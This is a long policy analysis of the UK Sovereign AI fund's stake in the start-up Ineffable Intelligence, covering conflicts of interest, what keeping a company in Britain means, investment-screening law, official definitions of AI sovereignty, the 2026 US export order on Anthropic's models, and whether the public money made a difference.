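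The comparison with private funds is also limited, because a venture firm may refuse to tell newspapers what it paid but still reports to its investors. If Boardwave is right that the taxpayer is in effect the limited partner, the public is an investor that has not received such a report. The monthly reports Narayan described go to BTI's board, and he did not say that anyone would publish them.

Anyone can test the refusal with a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Public bodies can withhold information whose release would harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. BTI must also file annual accounts, although these may combine its holdings into a single total.

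### Conflicts of interest

The fund wants experienced investors to run it, and they usually own stakes in other companies. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding* reported that Wise would remain a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton while chairing the fund. If the fund bought shares in a company Balderton had invested in, the purchase could raise the value of Balderton's stake. Wise might also learn the plans of a start-up that Balderton wanted to invest in, or of one that competed with a company Balderton had already backed.

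There is no sign of such an overlap with Ineffable. Balderton is not among the named investors in the round. London Tech Week's speaker profile, *James Wise*, lists some of the companies he works with, including Writer and Quantum Systems, but not Ineffable.

The rules Wise follows are harder to find. The UK government published a detailed list of interests for Ian Hogarth, another venture investor, who chaired the AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. The list included his directorships and shareholdings, and described measures he had agreed with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. No equivalent list for Wise had come to light by December 2026. He may well have agreed similar measures in private, but the public can't check them.

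Ashman's case has attracted more attention, partly because she is the daughter-in-law of former prime minister Tony Blair. She spent a decade as a venture investor and was a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Narayan told Parliament that more than 60 people had competed for the job in a five-stage process, and that ministers had no part in the choice.

Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says that Ashman takes no part in decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. She agreed the details with the permanent secretary. The statement doesn't name any companies, so readers can't tell which decisions she has to stay out of.

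On 4 December 2026, Williamson (2026) reported on leaked disclosures in the article *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit*. The disclosures showed that Ashman still had an interest in companies she had backed as a private investor, and that she stood to profit from three start-ups that the fund supports. The article covers CuspAI, which uses AI to look for new materials, and the chip designer Olix, among others. Venture capitalists often keep a share of the profits on their old investments for years after they leave a firm, so such an interest is not surprising.

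The leak suggests that Ashman declared her interests to the government. Declaring them does not establish whether she stepped aside when she should have. The fund announced its investment in Olix on 3 August, when she was already in charge. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* described Olix as one of five companies in which the fund had bought shares.

Recusal works best for a single vote and is harder to apply to the everyday work of running a fund, such as deciding which industries to favour or which founders to meet. When Ashman recuses herself, the people who decide may include her own staff, who know which companies she has invested in. A public list of her interests would show outsiders where conflicts might arise, though it would not remove this problem.

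Ashman had no say as managing partner in the April investment in Ineffable because she had not yet joined, and LocalGlobe and Latitude are not among the round's named investors. But the fund's statement doesn't rule out a personal interest in Ineffable. Such an interest could matter if the company raised money again, because her committee would normally decide whether to buy more shares.

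## What it means to keep a company anchored in Britain

Ministers called Ineffable "anchored in Britain" without saying whether they meant its registered office, its laboratory or its investors, which can each be in a different country. Its registered office is in Altrincham, a town near Manchester, at an address that 1,399 companies used, according to CorpSignals. The company itself is based in London, and American firms led its seed round.

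### What "anchored" can mean

The word could refer to at least eight things:

- the legal seat, meaning the country under whose law the company exists
- the headquarters, where senior managers work and make decisions
- the research staff
- the intellectual property, such as patents, code and trained models
- control, meaning the power to appoint directors and approve a sale
- ownership, meaning who gains when the shares rise in value
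- the stock listing, meaning the exchange where the public can buy the shares
- tax, both on the company's profits and on its employees' pay.

A company can be British by some of these measures and foreign by others, and each measure benefits different people. Researchers who live in Britain pay tax there, train younger colleagues and sometimes start companies of their own. Shareholders collect their gains wherever they live. A London listing brings work to the City's banks and law firms, but British savers can also buy shares listed in New York.

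Officials wrote mostly about staff and operations, but they also described larger aims than keeping a laboratory open. The UK government said the two public investors would support Ineffable as it "grows its team and scales its operations from the UK". In the government's press release for the fund's launch earlier in April, Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, spoke of "strategic national champions" that "start, scale and stay here in Britain". A national champion normally has owners or managers at home as well as staff, and Sovereign AI's strategy essay says that Britain needs "strategic control".

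### How Ineffable measures up

Ineffable is a private limited company incorporated in England and Wales, and companies formed in the UK normally owe corporation tax there. The British Business Bank describes Ineffable as "UK-headquartered", and Silver lives in Britain. Rose, the only director CorpSignals listed as living abroad, left the board in July.

Ineffable named six recruits as cofounders in September, and they are the best evidence about its research staff. Apps, Czarnecki and Oh worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Espeholt helped to build Google's MetNet weather models. Constantin described the hiring as rebuilding a particular DeepMind team. Given that team's history, most of the work will probably happen in London, but neither Constantin nor Kahn reported where the six would be, and Gorham's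 old firm is in Seattle. Ineffable confirmed the appointments and declined to say more.

Even if all six work in London, Britain may have gained fewer than six people, because anyone who moved from Google DeepMind's London office was already in the country. An American company used to direct those researchers' work, and now a company controlled by a British resident does. Kahn described the appointments as part of a wave of departures from Google DeepMind to rival AI companies, so Ineffable may also have kept some researchers from going abroad.

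Under British law, an employer normally owns the inventions and code its researchers produce as part of their jobs, so Ineffable's intellectual property probably belongs to the English company. But Ineffable has published no results, and much of what is valuable may still be unwritten knowledge that the researchers would take with them if they left.

Silver appears to hold a large majority of the votes, which keeps control in Britain as long as he stays there. It is harder to say who in Britain would benefit from the ownership. Many of the seed investors are American, and the charities that receive Silver's pledged proceeds could work anywhere. A company with a British majority owner might therefore make very few people in Britain richer.

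Ineffable has no stock listing and will owe little corporation tax until it makes a profit. British research tax relief can also pay cash to loss-making companies. For now, the main tax revenue comes from wages. Ineffable has not published its headcount or salaries, but if it employed, for example, a hundred researchers in Britain on £300,000 each, they and the company would pay about £17 million a year in income tax and national insurance at 2026–27 rates, compared with the Bank's total investment of £14.8 million. That comparison suggests why a government might care more about where people work than about a stake of less than 1%.

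### DeepMind: foreign owner, London laboratory

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, a little over three years after DeepMind was founded. The laboratory stayed in London and grew. After the sale, it developed AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

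DeepMind's research staff stayed in Britain after Google bought the company in 2014, but control moved abroad immediately. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure within Google and did not get one. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its Californian AI group, and the combined organisation put much of its effort into Gemini. Any rise in DeepMind's value after the sale belonged to the shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

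James Wise, the fund's chair, sees gains as well as losses for Britain in DeepMind's sale to Google. In the Anglofuturism podcast *James Wise: This is how Britain wins the AI race*, he pointed to the income tax that DeepMind's staff have paid, the team that remained and the billions Alphabet has spent on it. Ineffable is good evidence for his view, since Silver and four of the six cofounders came from Google DeepMind. But nobody can know what an independent DeepMind would have become. It might have run out of money before AlphaGo, or it might have grown into a British company worth far more than Google paid.

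### Arm: five years of binding promises

Arm, a Cambridge company, designs the processors used in nearly all smartphones. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought it in 2016 for about £24 billion. Arm's shares traded on the London Stock Exchange, so the bid came under the Takeover Code, which allows a bidder to make legally binding promises. SoftBank promised to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double the British workforce within five years.

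SoftBank kept both promises, which expired in September 2021. In March 2022, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with many of the losses in Britain. Binding commitments can evidently keep jobs in a country, but only while they are in force.

British ministers then lobbied for Arm to return to the London market. Arm listed only in New York, in September 2023, and SoftBank kept about 90% of the shares. Wise said in the podcast that Britain's best companies list abroad because the London exchange is faltering. Arm is still an English company with its headquarters in Cambridge and much of its engineering in Britain, though its chief executive works from California.

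In its essay, Sovereign AI calls DeepMind and Arm "standout successes" but regrets that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. Britain neither owns nor controls either company, so the fund must be giving most weight to where the work happens. By that standard, Ineffable would still count as a success if Google bought the rest of it and kept the London laboratory.

### Odyssey: a company in two places

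Odyssey builds AI that generates interactive video worlds, and it operates in Britain and California. It was one of the six companies that received time on public supercomputers in April, but the fund did not buy shares in it.

If Odyssey uses that time to expand its London team, Britain gains research jobs. But colleagues in California can use the London team's findings the same day. The company could also gradually shift its hiring to California without announcing a departure. When a company has two bases, there may be no single event, such as a sale or a change of address, from which the government can tell that it has left.

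### Three possible futures for Ineffable

If an American company bought every share in Ineffable in 2028 and kept the laboratory in London, Silver would no longer have the final say, and the new owner would decide what the researchers work on.

Instead of selling, Ineffable's shareholders could exchange their shares for shares in a new parent company in Delaware, the American state where many large companies have their legal seat. The same people would own the same percentages, and Silver would still run the business from London. Start-ups often make this change, which lawyers call a "flip", because American investors prefer to buy shares in American companies.

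In another future, the company stays English and Silver stays in London with his shares, but most of the researchers move to San Francisco.

In the table, "fails" means that Ineffable would no longer be anchored in Britain in that sense.

| Meaning | American buyer | American parent | Researchers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Holds for the subsidiary only | Fails at the top | Holds |
| Headquarters | Probably fails | Holds while Silver stays | Holds, mostly in name |
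| Research staff | Holds at first | Holds | Fails |
| Intellectual property | Fails, as the buyer controls it | At risk | Holds on paper |
| Control | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Ownership | Fails | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stock listing | Fails, with no separate shares to list | New York more likely | Unchanged |
| Tax | Wages hold, profits at risk | Wages hold, profits at risk | Wages fail |

The sale fails the most tests, but it could also make the public investors look very successful just as Britain loses control of the company. At a price of $20 billion, the Bank's 0.39% stake would bring in about $78 million, nearly four times what it paid, assuming no dilution since then.

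The number of failed tests is a poor measure of the harm to Britain, however. If the researchers left, the company would fail only two tests outright, but this would be the worst outcome for Britain in the short run, because a laboratory without researchers has little left to own or tax. A Delaware parent would attract hostile headlines but might change almost nothing in London. For a company with no product, where the researchers work and who controls the company seem to matter most, because the researchers provide nearly all of the present benefit and whoever controls the company can decide to move them.

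### Conditions and golden shares

The state's contract with a company could require the company to keep a certain share of its research staff in Britain, or to repay public support if it left. The state might also ask for a veto over any sale. *State capital meets supercomputing*, a note on the fund's launch by the law firm Bristows, observed that other countries' investment funds often seek commitments to keep research at home. It was not clear then whether the British fund would do the same.

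Promises to stay in Britain are hard to enforce. British courts are reluctant to order a business to keep operating, and the country's loss when a laboratory closes is hard to value in pounds. A clause that requires the company to repay a stated sum is more practical, but it only deters a company if the sum is large relative to its funds. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion, so repaying a few million pounds would not affect its choice of city.

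A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions, however small its stake. British governments kept such shares in several of the companies they privatised in the 1980s, and the state still has one in the weapons maker BAE Systems and another in the engine maker Rolls-Royce. These shares protect limits on foreign shareholdings, among other things. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. That share restricts relocation directly, since US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transfer jobs abroad.

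Nobody involved in the Ineffable deal has mentioned a golden share. Creating one would take a special resolution, which Silver could probably pass alone unless the private investors have a contractual veto. They would have good reason to use it, because a buyer would pay less for a company that needs a minister's permission to relocate.

### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to Ineffable whether or not the state owns any shares. It lets ministers examine a deal in which somebody gains control of a company, and then block it, reverse it or impose conditions. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval if the deal takes its shares or votes:

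- from 25% or less to more than 25%
- from 50% or less to more than 50%
- from below 75% to 75% or more.

Such a deal is legally void if the buyer completes it without approval. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, generally for up to five years, including purchases of smaller stakes that bring real influence over a company's policy. The combined stake of the investors in Ineffable's seed round was below the lowest threshold.

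The 2021 regulations defined the AI sector narrowly, covering companies that develop AI to identify or track objects, people or events, AI for advanced robotics, and AI for cyber security. A superlearner practising mathematics in a simulator does not obviously fit any of these. The government consulted in 2025 on redrawing the sectors, so a buyer would have to check the wording in force at the time of the sale. Even if notification were voluntary, ministers could call in the sale of a company like Ineffable.

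An American buyer taking all the shares would cross every threshold in the Act. A new Delaware parent would probably cross them too, even with the same people behind it, because a different company would then own Ineffable. The Act would not apply to researchers who simply moved to San Francisco, because an employee's move is not an acquisition, but it can cover the technology they leave behind. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

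Ministers can use these powers only against a risk to national security, so lost jobs, lost tax revenue or hurt national pride would not be enough. The five deals they blocked or reversed in 2022 all involved buyers with Chinese or Russian links. Ministers could in principle find a security risk in a sale to Google or Nvidia, but they would have to treat a company from Britain's closest ally as a threat, even though both companies already own part of Ineffable.

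### Softer ties

The fund relies mainly on making Britain attractive to companies. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* lists early government contracts and money for building datasets among the fund's offers, along with the computing time and visas. The strategy essay describes the purpose as "building the roots" that keep companies in the country.

The fund also pays the legal fees of start-ups that want to restructure as UK limited companies, according to *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a guide by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya. This flip in the opposite direction gives a company a British legal seat, but the company could later move it back to the US.

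A government contract is probably a stronger tie, because a company that earns its revenue from the National Health Service needs staff who can work with it. Ineffable has nothing to sell yet. Its strongest ties are Silver's home, his post at University College London, and the many former colleagues who live nearby, none of which the state created in April.

### The New Contract's findings

Tom Darling reported in *Who owns the future?*, a July 2026 New Statesman article, that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to the investments. His organisation, The New Contract, had obtained this information through freedom of information requests. Darling argued that the state was therefore "helpless" to stop these companies from moving abroad or being sold to a large technology firm.

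The article doesn't give the number of companies or their names, or define "US-owned", which could mean that a company has an American parent or that American investors hold most of its shares. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) reported later in July that the fund had invested in three start-ups. If the count covered only those three, at least two would have to be US-owned to exceed one in three, and a critic would surely have written "two-thirds". The New Contract probably also counted companies that had received only supercomputer time. If it counted the eight companies that officials said they had backed in April, at least three would have to be US-owned.

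The public has no shares in the companies that received only computing time. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* has separate entries for a "portfolio company" and a "compute recipient". When an American-owned company receives only free computing time, it is fair to ask who benefits from public machines, but the fund has not invested in that company.

Ineffable is very unlikely to be among the US-owned companies. Darling does not name it, and Silver appears to own most of it. It would count as US-owned only under a definition loose enough to include any company with American lead investors.

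The finding about conditions probably covers the fund's investment in Ineffable, which was one of its first two, but it does not cover the British Business Bank's investment. "No conditions" must mean no conditions about location or ownership, because Mishcon de Reya counted five companies that had given the fund a right of first refusal.

Darling's word "helpless" is too strong for takeovers, since ministers could use the 2021 Act against a buyer that threatened national security. It is nearly accurate for relocation, because no known power would allow the government to stop Silver from moving the laboratory to California.

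### Would conditions drive founders away?

The fund's list of frequently asked questions includes what happens if a portfolio company moves abroad and whether the fund attaches conditions to keep companies in the UK. Sovereign AI probably doesn't attach such conditions, because it has promised to match private investors' terms, and private investors rarely care where a company is based as long as its value rises.

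*Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, summarises the approach as "incentives, not mandates" and judges it probably right, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. Founders with other offers can refuse conditions, so a fund that insisted on a promise to stay in Britain could end up with the companies that nobody else wanted.

Silver had more than a billion dollars from private investors, so he would have lost very little by rejecting the fund's money if it had demanded a veto over moving the company. The other investors might also have objected, since a promise to stay in London could lower the price of their shares.

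But Travers Smith also pointed out that incentives have to compete with what founders can get elsewhere. It noted that many of Britain's best founders move to the United States for its more plentiful capital and larger markets, and that British capital is scarce at the growth stage, when companies need much larger sums. Free computing and ten visas may mean a great deal to a company of eight people, but they mean less to one choosing between a London investor with £50 million and a Californian one with £1 billion.

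The argument against conditions is also weaker when they are mild than when they amount to a veto. A founder who intends to stay gives up little by agreeing to tell the government six months before moving the research team, or before signing a sale. Notice would give ministers time to make a better offer or to consider their powers under the 2021 Act, though it would not keep anybody in Britain. Subsidy law is no obstacle, because a condition makes the state's money less generous to the company.

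The fund could most easily start by attaching conditions to free supercomputer time. No private investor offers computing time free, so the fund has no market practice to match, and it already asks some recipients for a right of first refusal in return. That request does not seem to have deterred start-ups, since Mishcon de Reya reported in May that another thirty companies were in the pipeline for computing time.

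## What the British government means by sovereign AI

Ministers want AI companies to stay in Britain partly for the jobs and tax revenue, but the fund's name suggests a larger aim. British officials have used "sovereign AI" to mean several things, and Ineffable could help with some of them but not others.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Suppose a British hospital reads its scans with an American AI model, which runs on American chips in an American company's data centre. Self-sufficiency would mean replacing all of this with British equivalents. Control would mean British managers, ministers or courts could decide how and on what terms the system works, whoever built it. Resilience would mean the hospital could carry on if the supplier withdrew, perhaps by switching to a second model it had already tested.

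Leverage means being hard for others to do without. The hospital would still depend on the American model, but the Americans would hesitate to withdraw it because Britain supplied something they needed.

These aims can conflict. Money spent on a British chip can't also fund a backup model, and a country that traded less in AI would have fewer customers depending on it.

### The official definitions

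In December 2025, the House of Commons science committee asked Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain had, and explain how to measure it. Kendall (2025) replied on 18 December that it meant giving Britain the means to become "a global leader in AI". She wrote that Britain needed its own infrastructure, and companies that could compete with the incumbents. Almost any spending on British AI would fit this definition. She then listed programmes and their budgets, but did not explain how to measure the capability.

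*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a briefing from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, had already defined a sovereign AI agenda more tightly, as one that preserves Britain's ability to make strategic choices about AI. It concluded that the government's approach could not yet deliver this.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, tried again as a constituency MP. On 31 March she wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to ask how the government defined sovereignty and what AI capability Britain now had (Onwurah, 2026). Narayan (2026) began his reply by calling the topic "complex and multifaceted".

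Kendall gave a much fuller answer on 28 April in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. The government had announced its investment in Ineffable the day before, and she mentioned the deal. In the speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that AI sovereignty for Britain meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in the most important areas, not isolation. She also wanted "greater leverage", which required Britain to become "a keystone in the global tech architecture". To get there, the government would back more British AI companies and work more closely with other middle-sized powers.

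In its May essay, Sovereign AI made a similar choice in business terms. It promised a "sovereign edge" rather than a "sovereign wall" around every part of the industry, meaning it would concentrate money where Britain is already strong and public backing could be decisive. One of the fund's five areas is "next gen" models, where Ineffable most obviously fits.

On 1 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the fund would reduce strategic dependence and give the country "a stake in a world economy transformed by AI", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. She said it was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or make Britain self-sufficient. Later in the session, she defined sovereignty as having the "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve British interests. Of these three, access notably depends on what other countries allow.

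| Statement | Self-sufficiency | Control | Resilience | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's letter, December 2025 | Partly, through domestic infrastructure | Not mentioned | Only as "security" | Not mentioned |
| Kendall's speech, April 2026 | Ruled out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sovereign AI's essay, May 2026 | Ruled out | Yes, over companies | Not mentioned | Yes, through "indispensable" companies |
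| Minister in the Lords, June 2026 | Ruled out | Not mentioned | Yes | Partly, as "influence" |

Official thinking therefore moved from self-sufficiency towards leverage in about six months. The change makes sense for a country with Britain's budget, but leverage is the hardest of the four to measure, and none of these statements includes a way to tell whether Britain has gained any.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, defined AI sovereignty as having enough influence (EconoTimes, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*). The council sent its advice in July, and the government published it in October. The council warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" instead of developing its own technology (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). The trade body UKAI called the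 government's approach too fragmented (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*).

### The argument for leverage

Applied to Ineffable, the argument has four steps:

1. Britain cannot build every layer of AI, from power stations and chips to models and applications.
2. It can become hard to do without in some layers.
3. A frontier AI laboratory in London is a good place to do so.
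4. A public stake helps Britain to secure that laboratory.

Kendall's speech comes close to this. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) make a similar case from outside government in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They describe British AI companies as something to offer the United States and China in return for access to those countries' capabilities. They name the chip designers Fractile and Olix as promising British companies, but don't name Ineffable.

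Almost everyone agrees that Britain cannot build everything AI requires. Even American companies rely on Taiwan to manufacture their most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But a country that can't make chips may still be able to train a good model, so weakness in one layer is no reason to give up on the others. The fund replies that it has to concentrate its resources, which is reasonable given that it has £500 million in total and Ineffable alone raised more than £800 million.

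ASML also shows that a medium-sized country can become indispensable, because no other company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government, under American pressure, has stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China. Even with about as strong a position as a country its size could hope for, the Netherlands doesn't decide alone how to use it.

A supporter could reply that Britain doesn't need a monopoly, only expertise that others would be worse off without. Cavanaugh and Singer point to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models earlier in 2026. In September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*,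 which cited the Financial Times. Similar American organisations did get access. One omission doesn't end the relationship, but Anthropic was evidently able to launch a major model without British help.

The claim about a London laboratory has a similar problem. Google DeepMind has been in London since 2010 and has achieved far more than Ineffable, but in August 2026 Google moved the leadership of its AI work from London to California (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Excellent researchers in London give Britain little leverage if their leaders are in California.

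Ineffable is better placed in this respect, since Silver appears to control it and lives in Britain. But nobody depends on Ineffable yet. It would become hard to replace only if its superlearner worked and competitors could not soon build their own. The second condition is hard to meet. DeepMind published its method for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and by the following May Facebook had released a strong Go program that used the same approach.

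The last step is the weakest, because the public holding is probably below 1% and has no known conditions attached. The fund's computing time and visas may well help persuade a founder to stay, but they give ministers no power to use in a dispute with another country. Such powers come from law and don't depend on owning shares.

The argument also assumes that Britain would be willing to use its leverage. A threat to withhold British technology from the United States would be a serious step between allies, and Kendall said in the same speech that her plans should not weaken the relationship. She may have meant only that a useful partner gets better treatment without making threats.

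### The Google Cloud agreement

On 16 June 2026, Ineffable agreed to run its research on Google's computers. Google Cloud (2026), which rents out Google's computing, announced that Ineffable would use one of the largest clusters of its A5X machines. These contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Rubin is the graphics processor that does most of the AI work, and Vera is the general-purpose processor beside it. The graphics processors are wired together in racks of 72 so that they can work almost as one.

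The announcement does not give the number, cost or location of the processors Ineffable will use. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that A5X machines can work together in groups of up to nearly a million Rubin processors. That is the limit of the design, not the size of Ineffable's order.

Google Cloud calls itself Ineffable's "preferred" partner, while Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, called it the "exclusive" one. "Preferred" is probably more reliable because it is the companies' own word. The difference matters for resilience, because a company with a preferred supplier can keep a second one ready.

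Google and Nvidia are now shareholders in Ineffable as well as its main suppliers, and Google also competes with it. As shareholders, they would lose money if they stopped supplying it, so they seem unlikely to do so for commercial reasons. An order from the American government to stop is the more serious risk, because neither company could refuse it.

Putting the machines in Britain would only partly help. American officials could not easily remove a rack from a British data centre, but Google would still operate it and have to obey American law. Computer Weekly reported that Civio, a British cloud company, said in evidence to Parliament that the US Cloud Act lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction, wherever the data are held.

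If the supply stopped, much of Ineffable would remain British. It would still be an English company, with its code, its unspent money, and its researchers in London, including most or all of the senior people it hired from Google DeepMind. It would also keep any trained models it had copied to its own machines. It would lose access to models stored only with Google, but it could guard against this cheaply by keeping a recent copy elsewhere.

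Without computers, the research would nearly stop, because a superlearner needs them to generate new data. A laboratory that trains on text could at least prepare its data in the meantime.

Ineffable could turn to Britain's public supercomputers. The fund offers each company up to a million GPU hours, enough to run about 114 processors for a year. Two racks in Google's cluster hold more processors than that, and newer ones. In an emergency, the government could offer more by taking time away from other researchers. The largest of the supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and ranks 15th in the world (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). But it also uses Nvidia processors. They would keep working if exports stopped, though Britain would need Nvidia's help to repair or replace them.

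British-designed chips might eventually reduce this dependence, which is partly why the fund invested in Fractile in November. For now, the best-known British contribution to Ineffable's computers comes from the Cambridge company Arm, whose architecture Nvidia uses in its Vera processor. By Kendall's reasoning, this should make Britain a keystone in the supply chain on which Ineffable relies. But Arm doesn't give Britain a practical way to bargain, because its Japanese owner would lose a great deal of money if it stopped licensing its designs to Nvidia, and no British minister has suggested using Arm to guarantee anybody's supply.

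### The American export controls of June 2026

Four days before the Google Cloud announcement, the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, and also offered a related model, Mythos 5, to approved organisations. At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

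The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can count as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, which could make the model more useful to hackers. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the safeguards before the launch, so the British government probably knew more about them than almost any other foreign government.

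Despite this knowledge, Britain did not get an exemption. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for one, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the controls for everybody than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

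On 26 June the US government made an exception to its controls and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, all in the United States, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic then began working with the government to widen access to Mythos.

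Britain therefore got Fable back at the same time as everyone else. This counts against the gentler version of leverage, in which a useful ally gets better treatment without making threats. But it is only one case, and an unusual one, because the White House was already in a long dispute with Anthropic and Britain may not have been a major consideration.

The practical damage was probably small, because the ban lasted less than three weeks and British companies could still use other American models. The precedent was more worrying. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) argued that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build products on American models would be a step behind their American competitors. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the US government's request.

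Britain could not have used its shares in Ineffable to change any of this. Ineffable was seven months old and had no model to lend to a British company and nothing that the Americans needed. Owning all of it instead of 0.66% would not have helped Starmer that weekend. The American government acted through export law and needed no shares in Anthropic.

A mature British laboratory could do more. Suppose that by 2032 Ineffable has a system that designs better battery materials than any American model. If the US government then cut off British access to some other AI, British manufacturers would still have Ineffable's system, and the British government could offer the Americans access to it as part of a deal. Ministers could also restrict its export under the Export Control Act 2002 if the technology fell within the rules, whether or not the government owned a stake in the company.

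But the Americans could do more harm in return if the system still ran on Google's computers. Losing access to new battery designs would hurt American companies over years, while switching off the computers would stop the laboratory's learning the same day. Ineffable would be in a much stronger position if it could run a finished copy of the system on machines in Britain that no American company operated. The copy would stop improving, but it would still design batteries.

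Even if Ineffable is very successful, it might not replace what Britain lost in June. Cyber defenders wanted Mythos to find weaknesses in software, and a system that excelled at chemistry would not help them do that.

### Calls for a national model

Several peers had wanted a more direct approach. In the Lords on 1 June, eleven days before the American order, Lady Berger said that France, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Ukraine were investing in their own sovereign models, and asked whether the fund might invest in one for Britain. Another peer feared that Britain relied "far too much on the powerful tech bros of America", and a third suggested an open-source model developed with allies.

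The minister did not rule out a national model but repeated the fund's list of priorities. She said Britain benefits from international suppliers and should build where it can realistically have an advantage. She declined to give a government view on the open-source proposal.

The peers' case looked stronger after 12 June, because a letter from Washington could not take away a model that Britain owned outright and ran on British machines. The idea evidently had some appeal to defence companies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reported that a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain.

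Even with its own model, Britain would not be fully independent, because the model would need foreign chips and would probably use methods developed abroad. Pursuing independence could also do harm. A hospital required to use a weaker British model would give its patients worse care every day to avoid a disruption that might never come. The fund makes the same point in its essay, arguing that a sovereign wall could shut Britain out of the best foreign breakthroughs.

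A national model could still be useful without matching the best American ones. Olson describes Britain's approach as a modest bet on AI good enough for a bank or an oil company to use if it lost access to an American model, and thinks this may be more feasible than France's attempt to build a rival to OpenAI. Businesses can partly protect themselves against such a loss by using open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and by designing their systems so that they can switch suppliers. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, called this "operational sovereignty" and pointed out that a strategic dependency remains if foreign companies control the most capable models.

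The investment in Ineffable is meant to reduce that remaining dependency, but it could take many years to do so, if it ever does. A hospital that lost access to its American model tomorrow would get more help from a slightly older open model that had already been tested and was running on a computer in Britain.

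## Whether the public money made a difference

Ineffable would almost certainly have set up in London and raised about a billion dollars even without the British government's support. Silver had chosen the city and begun raising the money before the Sovereign AI fund opened. Public support may have helped a little and could matter more later, but there is little evidence of either so far.

### What counts as a difference

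Additionality is the difference public money makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a company wants £10 million but can raise only £7 million privately. A public investor who supplies the other £3 million has added £3 million. If private investors would have supplied the full £10 million, but put in only £7 million to make room for the state, the state has added nothing. Evaluators call this "deadweight". The company raises £10 million in both cases, so its accounts can't be used to tell whether the public money made a difference.

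Financial return does not show whether the public money made a difference. The state could triple its £3 million in a company that never needed the money, or lose all of a loan that kept a good company in business. Publicity does not show it either, since a minister's quotation in a press release proves only that the state took part.

To justify the Ineffable investment by its additionality, a supporter has to show that without the state's offer the company would have been smaller, slower to start or based somewhere else. The gain to Britain must also have exceeded the cost.

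### The round without the state

The Bank supplied 1.8% of the $1.1 billion. If the fund put in £20 million ($27 million), its highest published limit, Ineffable would still have raised about $1.05 billion without either investment. It could have raised more if private investors had bought those shares instead.

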